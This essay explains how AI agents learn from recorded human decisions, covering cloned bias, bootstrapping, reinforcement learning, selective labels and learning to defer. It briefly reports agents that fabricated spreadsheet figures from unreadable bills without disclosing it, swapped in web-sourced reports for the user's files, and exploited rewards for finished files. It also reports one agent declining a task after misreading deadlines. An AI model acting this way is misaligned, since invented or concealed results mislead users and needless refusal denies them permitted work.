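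An agent trained on recordings from a good heart clinic before the trial would have learned to prescribe these drugs. The recordings would have shown skilled doctors who largely agreed with one another, so methods for handling disagreement or estimating skill would have corrected little. Checking the results wouldn't have helped either, because the patient's next heart trace would have shown fewer extra beats, as the doctor intended.

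Even a record of who died could have misled the clinic. Doctors choose which patients to treat, so a higher death rate among treated patients might only mean that those patients were sicker to begin with. The trial ruled out that explanation by assigning the drugs at random. Few companies could run such a trial for every step of a job, and most would have to rely on other people's research.

Most of what the clinic recorded would still be useful after the trial, including how its doctors read heart traces and took patients' histories. If the clinic had noted the reason for each prescription, it could have searched for "to suppress extra beats" and found the decisions to remove. If it had recorded only the click on the drug's name, someone would have to go through the cases and work out why the doctor chose it.

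### When the practice was wrong from the start

An accurate copy of people's decisions reproduces any discrimination in them. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used for the first screening of applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed it to save work and make selection more consistent. He analysed how the staff chose candidates, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

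The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Lowry and Macpherson emphasise that the program only reflected bias already present in the staff's decisions. Its close agreement with the panel therefore extended to the discrimination. A fair program would have disagreed with the panel about those 60 or so applicants, and anyone judging it by agreement would have rated it worse. A noise audit might not have exposed the problem either, because selectors who share a prejudice can agree closely with one another.

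Comparing St George's with other schools would have been falsely reassuring, because about 12% of its students had names that sounded non-European, compared with 5% at nearby Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers took account of qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names. Pooling the records of all 28 schools would have given a program more data with much the same bias.

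Two senior lecturers at St George's, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, according to a government statement in Parliament (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*). The school accepted that the bias was proven and revised its admissions.

By then the program had done all the initial selection for years. Many of the staff didn't know what was in it, and those who did had not reported the bias. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. Staff at a company that expects them to point out bad habits before an agent learns them may also have good reason to keep quiet.

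The commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied. The records the program used didn't include racial origin, so nobody could routinely measure the harm. A company can also test an agent by running the same case twice, changing only the surname. If the answer changes, the agent is using the name or something the name suggests. Removing names from the training data may not be enough, because a place of birth or a school can reveal the same information.

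According to a 2018 Reuters investigation by Jeffrey Dastin, Amazon trained an experimental tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected its treatment of particular terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations but, according to Reuters' sources, never relied on them alone.

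Giving recent records more weight doesn't help when a practice was always wrong, because the recent decisions are wrong too.

### Testing an odd step before dropping it

A recorded step that no longer seems to have a purpose may guard against something rare, but a company that knows its recordings may be outdated will be tempted to remove it. For example, when one of the shop's clerks looked up whether a product was under a safety recall, the conformance check counted the lookup as a mismatch. Hundreds of these lookups might find nothing before one stops the shop from reselling a heater recalled as a fire hazard.

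The clerk may be able to explain the step, but sometimes the person who introduced it has left. The shop could then try working without it, but a short trial proves little. If the chance of harm in each case is $p$, the chance of no harm in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Three cases without harm are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 63%. To show that the risk is below 1 in 500, the shop would need about 1,500 cases without harm. With a dangerous heater, it shouldn't run that experiment on customers at all.

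Replaying the hazard on a copy of the system is safer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this with five mistakes that AI agents had made while working on his documents. For each one, he restored the documents to their state just before he fixed the problem, then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task with and without the fix.

| Past mistake | Fix | Mistakes without the fix | Mistakes with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
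| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden punctuation mark in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

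Three of the fixes look unnecessary, but only the rule about reversed decisions had a fair test. In the punctuation test, a written ban stayed in place in both conditions. The agent never tried the destructive command, so the block was never tested. In the last test, the agent read the real date from the computer's clock, concluded that other deadlines were close, and refused to start. A replay therefore also needs to reproduce the original date.

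The study covers one person's documents, with three runs per condition, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi says this can't show that a failure is gone. More runs would be affordable. His 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 would cost around $35. If none failed, that would put the risk of failure below about 1% for the situation tested.

Without waiting for a real recall, the shop could build a practice case around a recalled heater and run its agent with and without the instruction to look up recalls. It could also vary the product and the wording of the customer's request. If the agent ever sends the heater back to the shelves when it runs without the instruction, the instruction should stay. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends repeating such tests when the model changes, since a newer model may no longer need a rule written for an older one.

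Replays work only for hazards that somebody can describe. If nobody knows what a step is for, the agent can keep doing it while the shop records how often it changes the decision. The shop doesn't have to prove that every step is useful. A recall lookup might take an agent two seconds and could prevent a house fire, so it is worth keeping even if it finds nothing for years. An unexplained step that delays every refund by a day needs much better evidence. The shop should immediately remove any rule that gives a lower score for a foreign surname.

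## How an agent can do better than the people it learned from

Removing the steps the shop knows to be wrong brings its agent up to the standard of a good clerk. The agent may also be able to *extend* what people do, which means doing something better or different that they did not show, such as paying a late refund when the courier scans the parcel.

An agent can outperform its demonstrators by making fewer slips, by learning from the results of its decisions, or by using tools and information that people have no time for. Each of these gains requires the agent to differ from a perfect copy of a person, so they are consistent with Christiano's point that a perfect model of a person leads only to mimicry.

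### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

Even a crude copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because the patients already had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis.

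For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. As in behaviour cloning, he chose the weights to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The table gives the correlation with the true diagnoses, where 0 is no better than guessing.

| | Psychologists' own ratings | Formulas copied from them |
|---|---|---|
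| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In 25 of the 29 comparisons, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

The formulas won because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, but a formula always gives the same answer. It also loses something, because it can't express a judgement such as "this score matters only if that one is high". Goldberg's equation for the net gain has one term for each effect:

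$$\text{gain} = G R_e (1 - R_s) \;-\; C \sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

$R_s$ measures how well the formula predicts the psychologist, and $R_e$ how well the best formula of this kind could predict the diagnoses. $G$ measures how well those two formulas agree, and $C$ how much of the psychologist's remaining judgement is useful. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The first term is then about 0.072 and the second about 0.046, so the formula gained more by removing noise than it lost by leaving out some good judgement.

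Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge *bootstrapping*, and the evidence supports it fairly well. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined the results of many such studies and found that the models did better than the people. The advantage was larger in studies that had an objective measure of a correct decision.

Still, 0.03 is a small gain. Goldberg got a much larger one, reaching 0.44, with a simple formula of the kind that researchers derive from real diagnoses instead of from anyone's opinion. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a formula "proper" if its weights are the best for predicting the result itself, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as a judge's predictions. A clone of a refund clerk is improper in this sense, however many recordings it learned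 from.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was also better than the typical formula, and a formula copied from that average did no better than the average itself. Averaging had already cancelled most of the chance errors, as well as many of the psychologists' personal quirks, which a formula copied from one person keeps.

Neither method removes a mistake that everyone makes. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will misuse that information in the same way. The admissions program at St George's did this with foreign surnames.

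### Chess players below a thousand

Language models can gain from the same effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. A player's rating is a number that rises as they beat stronger opponents. The models received only the moves and results as text, without the players' ratings, the rules of chess or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a chess program.

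The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Both successes depended on a setting called the *temperature*, which controls how often a model takes less likely actions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to giving a refund and 30% to refusing. At a temperature of 1, it will refuse 30% of the time. At 0.5, it will refuse about 16% of the time, and close to 0 it will almost always give the refund. The chess models beat the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

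Zhang and colleagues consider a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. They prove that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't, on average, beat the best player it learned from, because it plays like a player picked at random for each move. At a low temperature, it plays the move the players make most often. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder away a queen. Since different players blunder in different positions, the most common move is often sound even where many individuals go wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions.

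They also found that the method needs variety in the data. If everyone has the same weakness, there is no majority to correct it. This probably helps explain why the model trained on 1500-rated players failed to surpass them, although stronger players also make fewer crude blunders for the method to remove.

A company can get this gain with little effort, because nobody has to find the careless refunds first. But a low temperature corrects only errors and can't resolve differences in what the clerks want.

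### How much a majority helps

Suppose three clerks each judge correctly whether a late return is honest in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

So a majority vote halves the error rate, from 20% to about 10%, without anyone learning anything new. The gain shrinks if the clerks tend to get the same cases wrong. In the middle row of the table, 10% of cases include a well-forged receipt that fools every clerk, and the clerks' other mistakes are independent.

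| Mistakes | Each clerk right | Majority of three right | Majority of a very large group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Half of them shared | 80% | 86.9% | Nearly 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the clerks share all their mistakes, voting doesn't help, and neither would hiring more clerks with the same training. You can't tell from a high level of agreement alone whether the clerks are all right or all in the bottom row.

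Voting makes things worse in cases that most people get wrong. If each of three clerks has a 40% chance of being right about a particular kind of fraud, the majority is right only 35% of the time. If clerk B is the only one who can recognise a forged receipt, the other two will outvote B. Among Goldberg's psychologists, the best individual scored 0.39 and the average of all 29 scored 0.35. Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, but neither consistency nor agreement with the group was a reliable guide.

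### Learning from results

If the people an agent learned from share a mistake, the agent can correct it only with information from another source. In reinforcement learning, that information is a score for how well each attempt went. Modern agents usually start from human examples and then improve by trial and error.

The training is closely related to behaviour cloning, which raises the probability of every action the clerk took. A simple form of reinforcement learning has the agent attempt the same task $K$ times and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that increases

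$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(R_k - \bar{R}\right) \sum_{i} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{k,i} \mid h_{k,i})$$

$R_k$ is the score of attempt $k$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average score. The second sum is the log probability from cloning, computed on the agent's own actions. Actions from attempts that scored above average become more likely, and actions from the other attempts become less likely. The agent then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

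Suppose an agent tries four times, in a practice copy of the shop's software, to refund a customer whose card has expired, and only one attempt succeeds. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each attempt is weighted by its score minus that average, so training makes the successful attempt's actions more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failed attempt's actions less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing.

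Human demonstrations matter because they help the agent succeed now and then, and they only have to be good enough to do that. If a clone of clerk A completes the form 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success. If an agent trained without demonstrations completes it 0.1% of the time, that chance is 1.6%, and most of the computing time is wasted.

The agent can then go beyond what it was shown. If it happens to wait for the courier's scan before paying a late refund, and the result scores well, training makes that choice more common, even though no clerk ever made it. But a cloned agent may try such an action very rarely, so its builders often have to encourage it to experiment in a simulation.

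*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

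A proof checker is an unusually good source of scores because it returns a result immediately and it is very hard to get an incorrect proof past it. Checks on office software can be much weaker. For example, a check that tested only whether a patient's record existed would have rewarded the agent that saved the wrong insurance number in the Windows tests.

A single score at the end of a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. That may help explain why small software-engineering models learned more from taking turns with a teacher than from their own attempts alone. A company that already has experts reviewing its agent's work would probably benefit from combining scores with the experts' corrections.

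### Working by other means

An agent can also do better than a clerk by checking records that a clerk has no time to read. Before paying a late refund, a clerk with four people waiting might glance at the customer's last few orders. An agent with access to the database could compare the request with every return in the shop's history in a few seconds. The recordings contain no example of this because no clerk could do it.

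Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, studied how much these differences matter in practice. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and paid three qualified freelancers to do each one with whatever tools they liked. Four agents then attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the coding agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers recorded the actions of both the freelancers and the agents, and used a language model to group those actions into steps.

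The agents and people shared 83% of their high-level steps, nearly always in the same order. But people carried out those steps in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code. The agents' rate of code use was 93.8%, and they wrote code even to make slides and design a company's web page.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | Many applications with visual interfaces | Code |
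| Time, on tasks that both completed correctly | | 88.3% less |
| Average cost per task | $24.79 | $0.94 (OpenHands with GPT-4o), $2.39 (with Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Success rate | | 32.5–49.5% lower |

The agents were faster and cheaper, but the kinds of errors they made are worrying. One task involved copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which was trivial for the freelancers. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible figures and delivered a finished spreadsheet without disclosing that it had invented them. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for company reports and used those instead.

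When an agent makes up figures, the cost of each task rises because someone has to check every result, including the correct ones. Suppose the agent that costs $2.39 per task succeeds half the time, and a person redoes each failed task for $24.79. Using the agent then saves money only if checking a result costs less than about $10. Checking a spreadsheet of made-up figures against the original bills could easily take as long as typing them in.

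Writing code may make errors easier to miss. Wang and colleagues point out that people who build something on the screen check it as they go, while people who produce it with a program have to open the result to check it. People also made improvements nobody had asked for. Two thirds of the freelancers who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the agents did.

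These agents date from 2025, so their success rates are probably out of date, but the study is more useful for showing where demonstrations help. When the researchers gave an agent a description of how a person had handled the bills, it opened them one at a time, as the person had, and got the figures right. In a different task, the Manus agent couldn't navigate the folders to find the files it needed. A description of the human method made no difference, because the agent already had the right method but couldn't carry it out. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

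A company may get more from an agent if it gives the agent a different method instead of having it imitate every click. For example, a recording of a clerk scrolling through 300 orders is evidence that someone needs to check the orders, but it doesn't show that an agent should check them by scrolling.

### The refunds that nobody paid

A lower error rate, a new tactic or a faster method is an improvement only if it leads to better results, so doing better than people did always requires a way to measure results. But records of past results are often incomplete, and which results are missing depends on the workers' decisions.

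Suppose the shop received 100 late returns last year. The clerks refunded 60 of them, and 6 of those 60 were fraudulent. The shop wants to know what the fraud rate would be if an agent refunded all 100. It doesn't know how many of the 40 customers it turned away were dishonest, so the rate could be anywhere from 6%, if none were, to 46%, if all were.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because the result is known only for the cases in which people took a particular action. The 10% rate among the refunds the shop paid would hold for the requests it refused only if the clerks had turned people away at random, but they presumably turned away customers who seemed suspicious. The table shows what the shop's records can establish about four possible agents.

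| The agent refunds | Known frauds | Cases with unknown results | Possible fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of the clerks' 60, leaving out 10 that include 4 frauds | 2 | 0 | 4% |
| The same 60 as the clerks | 6 | 0 | 10% |
| The clerks' 60 and 20 that they refused | 6 | 20 | 7.5–32.5% |
| All 100 | 6 | 40 | 6–46% |

The shop can calculate a stricter agent's fraud rate exactly from the records, but the records reveal little about a more generous agent's. They also can't show how many honest customers the clerks turned away, which might cost the shop more than the fraud does.

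The same problem arises with bail. A judge decides whether to jail defendants or release them before trial, partly by predicting whether they would commit a crime. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with a model that predicts this risk. It deals with the missing results partly by relying on the almost random assignment of cases to judges, which gives lenient and strict judges similar mixtures of defendants.

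The shop could use the same idea if customers are assigned to its clerks at random. Suppose two clerks each handle 100 late returns. The lenient clerk refunds 80, of which 16 are fraudulent, and the strict clerk refunds 60, of which 6 are fraudulent. The shop then has a model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient clerk's 80 refunds, without using their outcomes. If 13 of the 20 were fraudulent, the remaining 60 include 3 frauds. The model would then have refunded as many customers as the strict clerk with half the fraud, and the shop knows the outcome of every refund in the comparison.

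Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following a model's predictions in bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates come from a simulation, not from courts that used the model.

The judges might also have had aims that the model ignored, in which case a lower crime rate would not prove that they had decided badly. The researchers checked two such aims. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the model could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the most obvious objections, but a judge may also consider other things, such as whether the defendant has a child at home.

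A shop can run an experiment to get the missing results more freely than a court can. It could refund 10 of the 40 refused customers, chosen at random. If 3 of the 10 proved dishonest, its best estimate would be 12 frauds among the 40 and 18 among all 100. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be half or twice that, but at $40 a kettle the experiment would cost at most $400.

### Experience instead of human examples

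If an agent can learn from results what its demonstrators never knew, a company might reasonably ask why it should rely on demonstrations beyond the start of training. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that agents will learn mainly from their own experience and that human data will become a minor part of their training data.

They expect AI developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, while an agent can keep generating new experience as it gets better. They also argue that human data limits what an agent can learn. An agent that learned to reason from people living a thousand years ago would have explained physics in religious terms, and studying those people further would not have corrected it. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

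Silver and Sutton apply this argument to human scoring too. If an expert approves or rejects each action before anyone sees its consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer what they call *grounded rewards*, which are scores that come from the consequences. People can still supply these scores. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than a chef's opinion of the recipe. At the returns desk, this is a reason to ask customers how their cases went rather than ask clerk A what she would have done.

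The usual objection is that many jobs have no trustworthy score, and that an agent trained on a poor one will exploit it. Silver and Sutton partly concede the first point, noting that earlier reinforcement-learning programs mastered games with precise scores but never progressed to open-ended problems, where the rewards seem ill-defined. They think agents can now do so because the world has many measurable signals, such as costs, sales, error rates and exam results.

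Even with many signals, the right one may be missing. In the example of the 100 late returns, we again assume that 1% of refunds and 40% of refusals lead to a complaint.

| Policy | Loss to fraud, at $40 each | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Refund everyone | $240–$1,840 | 1 |
| Refund the clerks' 60 | $240 | About 17 |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | 40 |

An agent scored only on fraud losses will learn to refuse everyone, and one scored only on the number of complaints will learn to refund everyone. Both agents would be worse than the clerks, even though both scores are grounded in real events. To combine the scores, somebody has to decide how many dollars of fraud the shop would accept to avoid a complaint, a decision its managers have been putting off.

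Agents can also exploit a reward in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may make up data partly because their training rewarded them for producing a finished file, whatever was in it. The heart drugs of the 1980s are a more serious warning, because they improved patients' heart traces, a thoroughly grounded signal, but raised the death rate.

Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. A user would state a goal, a model would choose and combine signals to fit it, and that choice would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. They compare this to how people revise targets when they notice others gaming them, and admit that it doesn't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. They also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

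Such corrections should work well when a bad result appears quickly and the person it affects can complain. That covers a good deal of office work, including forms that a system rejects and totals that don't add up. They are poorly suited to cases where the people harmed can't tell that they were wronged. The applicants whom St George's turned away because of their names had no way of knowing the reason, so no complaint about it would have reached the program.

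Slow results are a problem even when someone eventually notices them. If fraud takes a month to discover and an agent decides 100 late returns a day, the agent will have made about 3,000 decisions before the shop learns how the first day's refunds turned out.

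## Choosing between imitating, extending and handing off

An agent can *hand off* a late return to a person instead of deciding it itself. This is the obvious protection against mistakes that take a month to discover. But people cost money, make mistakes too and have limited time, so the shop needs a rule for when the agent should hand off a case.

### When a program should decline to answer

The best-known rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on programs that read printed characters and published on the question in 1957 and 1970. In his setting, a program can either give an answer or reject the case. A wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the program's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. So the program should answer when

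$$p > 1 - c$$

and reject the case otherwise. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which $c$ differs from case to case, which would suit a shop whose supervisor is busier on Saturdays.

With two possible answers, the rule divides cases into three zones. When $c = 0.2$, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. The program only has to put each case on the correct side of each threshold, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action.

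The shop can apply the same rule in dollars. If a mistake costs $L$ and a hand-off costs $H$, the agent should act alone when its chance of being right is above $1 - H/L$. If a hand-off takes \$3 of a clerk's time, the threshold is 92.5% when a mistake costs \$40 and 98.5% when a mistake costs \$200. If a mistake costs less than \$3, the agent should never hand off.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. Suppose the agent gives its refunds a 95% probability of being right, but only 85% are. Acting alone then costs \$6 on average, twice the price of asking, even though 95% is above the threshold. If the agent's refusals are as accurate as it estimates, the shop could raise the threshold for refunds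 only.

### When the person can be wrong too

Chow's rule treats the person as a fixed price, as if every clerk were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent hands off case $i$ and 0 if it decides the case itself. With $\gamma$ as the cost of asking, training minimises

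$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\text{loss}(\text{agent}_i) + s_i\,\big(\text{loss}(\text{person}_i) + \gamma\big)\Big]$$

If the person's loss is the same in every case, this reduces to the older approach, with a single fixed price for rejecting.

Their example is a program that looks for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would hand those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should hand off that group's cases less often.

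Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for this setting. Once the cost of asking is included, the agent should hand off when

$$P(\text{agent wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \frac{H}{L}$$

If a clerk gets 5% of late returns wrong, and asking costs \$3 and an error costs \$40 as before, the agent should ask only when its own chance of error is above 12.5%. Under Chow's rule, it would ask above 7.5%, because the rule doesn't account for the clerk's mistakes.

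Their training method treats "hand off" as one more answer the model can give. For each past case, training rewards the model for giving probability to the correct answer. If the person got the case right, it also rewards giving probability to "hand off". Suppose that for some type of case, a refund is right 90% of the time and a clerk decides correctly 95% of the time. Ignoring the cost of asking the clerk, the ideal model divides its probability as follows:

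| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.90 / 1.95 | 46% |
| Refuse | 0.10 / 1.95 | 5% |
| Hand off | 0.95 / 1.95 | 49% |

"Hand off" comes out highest exactly when the clerk is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

Learning the task and the hand-off rule together matters most for a small model. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, and an expert handles the larger group perfectly. A simple model that learns the task first has to fit both groups and fits neither. If it learns the hand-off rule at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one.

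The expert may also have information that the model lacks, as clerk C does once she has phoned the supervisor. The agent can still learn which kinds of case to send to her.

### People who tire

A clerk's error rate is unlikely to stay at 5% all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

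Their method gives the agent a memory of whether the person's recent answers were right, so it hands off more often when the person is doing well. They tested it on labelling photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The table gives the combined accuracy of the agent and expert.

| Simulated expert | Ordinary learning to defer | Allowing for changes | The same, without feedback on the expert's answers |
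|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all of the gain remained without feedback, because the model had already learned when in a session each expert tended to make mistakes. A company might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple timetable, which would also avoid keeping a running record of each worker's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such a record for surveillance. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern.

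When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, although the third gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They also reported gains on chest X-rays and hate speech, but those tests used simulated experts, and in the X-ray test they exaggerated the experts' tiredness to make the methods easier to compare.

A company also has to find out what each person is good at. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a method that can work from as few as 20 past decisions per person. But its ten experts were artificial. Each was always right on some kinds of image and always wrong on the others, so 20 decisions revealed far more about them than 20 decisions would about clerk B.

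### People who are busy

Handing off also becomes less attractive as unanswered cases pile up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the cost. In each round, the cost is

$$c_{\text{wait}}\,B + c_{\text{ask}}\,A + c_{\text{error}}\,(1-A)(1-Y)$$

where $B$ is the number of cases already waiting, $A$ is 1 if the agent hands off the new case, and $Y$ is 1 if the agent's own answer is right. The best policy compares the expected cost of a mistake with the price of asking plus all the extra waiting that one more case will cause. The longer the queue, the less accurate the agent's own answer has to be before it should act on it.

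In their experiments, a mistake cost 1, a question cost 0.25, each waiting case cost 0.03 per round, and the experts cleared one case in 35% of rounds. If no more cases are due, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Hand off if the agent's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

When seven cases are waiting, the agent should go ahead even if its answer is probably wrong. A shop that finds this unacceptable needs another supervisor, because a better threshold won't give supervisors more time.

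The agent must also estimate its own accuracy as it works, with feedback only on the cases that a person reviews. If it gets its first cases right by luck, it may stop asking for help and never discover its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the agent act on the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so it asks more often at the beginning. But they assume that experts are always right, and Mou and colleagues assume that experts always have time. At the returns desk on a Saturday afternoon, experts would sometimes be wrong or too busy to help.

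### Whether asking would help

An agent can be very unsure about a case that nobody else can settle either. For example, it may be unable to tell from a photograph whether a receipt is genuine, and a clerk with only the same photograph may do no better. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that an agent should ask for help when it is likely to improve the result, rather than whenever the agent's confidence is low. On tasks with a definite answer, they count help as valuable if the agent would have been wrong alone and right with help.

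Their system limits how often the agent misses valuable help. It scores each case and asks for help when the score is above a threshold. It also asks in a small random share of the remaining cases, because it can't find out whether help would make a difference without asking.

One study tested three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. It compared its own system with letting each model decide when to ask for help, at the same rate of missed help. One group of the study's scoring methods resulted in fewer requests for help in all 12 combinations of model and task. So these models were bad at deciding when they needed help, although newer and larger ones may be better.

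The help came from databases, recorded facts and stronger models, which don't get tired or busy. The measure also leaves out cases where help turns a right answer into a wrong one. Such cases hardly matter when the helper is a reliable database, but they should count against asking a clerk who is wrong 5% of the time.

### Confidence about the wrong thing

All these rules need the probability that an action is right, but a cloned agent estimates the probability that a clerk would have taken it, which can be very different. For example, an agent trained only on recordings from before 1 March might give a probability of 99% to refunding a \$40 kettle. It would be correct about what clerk A used to do, and under Chow's rule it would pay the refund without asking anyone.

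| | The usual action is right | The usual action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks agree | High confidence, correct action (a refund on day 12 with a receipt) | High confidence, wrong action (a \$40 late refund after 1 March) |
| Clerks differ | Low confidence, needless hand-off (searching by order number or by surname) | Low confidence, useful hand-off (a form that most clerks fill in wrongly) |

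The upper right cell is the dangerous one because nothing prompts the agent to ask. Handing off low-confidence cases catches disagreement among the clerks but misses mistakes they all make. The admissions program at St George's closely matched the selectors' decisions, so this kind of confidence would have been high for many of its discriminatory decisions.

Asking a language model the same question many times has a similar weakness. Saketos and colleagues had two small models answer each question 20 times and used agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. Agreement was a better guide on school mathematics. A company would have to check how well agreement predicts accuracy on its own task before relying on it.

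Learning to defer has the same problem, because its training needs both the correct answer and the person's answer for each past case. The returns desk has recorded only what the clerks did. If the shop uses their decisions as the correct answers, the clerks count as right every time, and the agent learns to defer to them even where they are mistaken.

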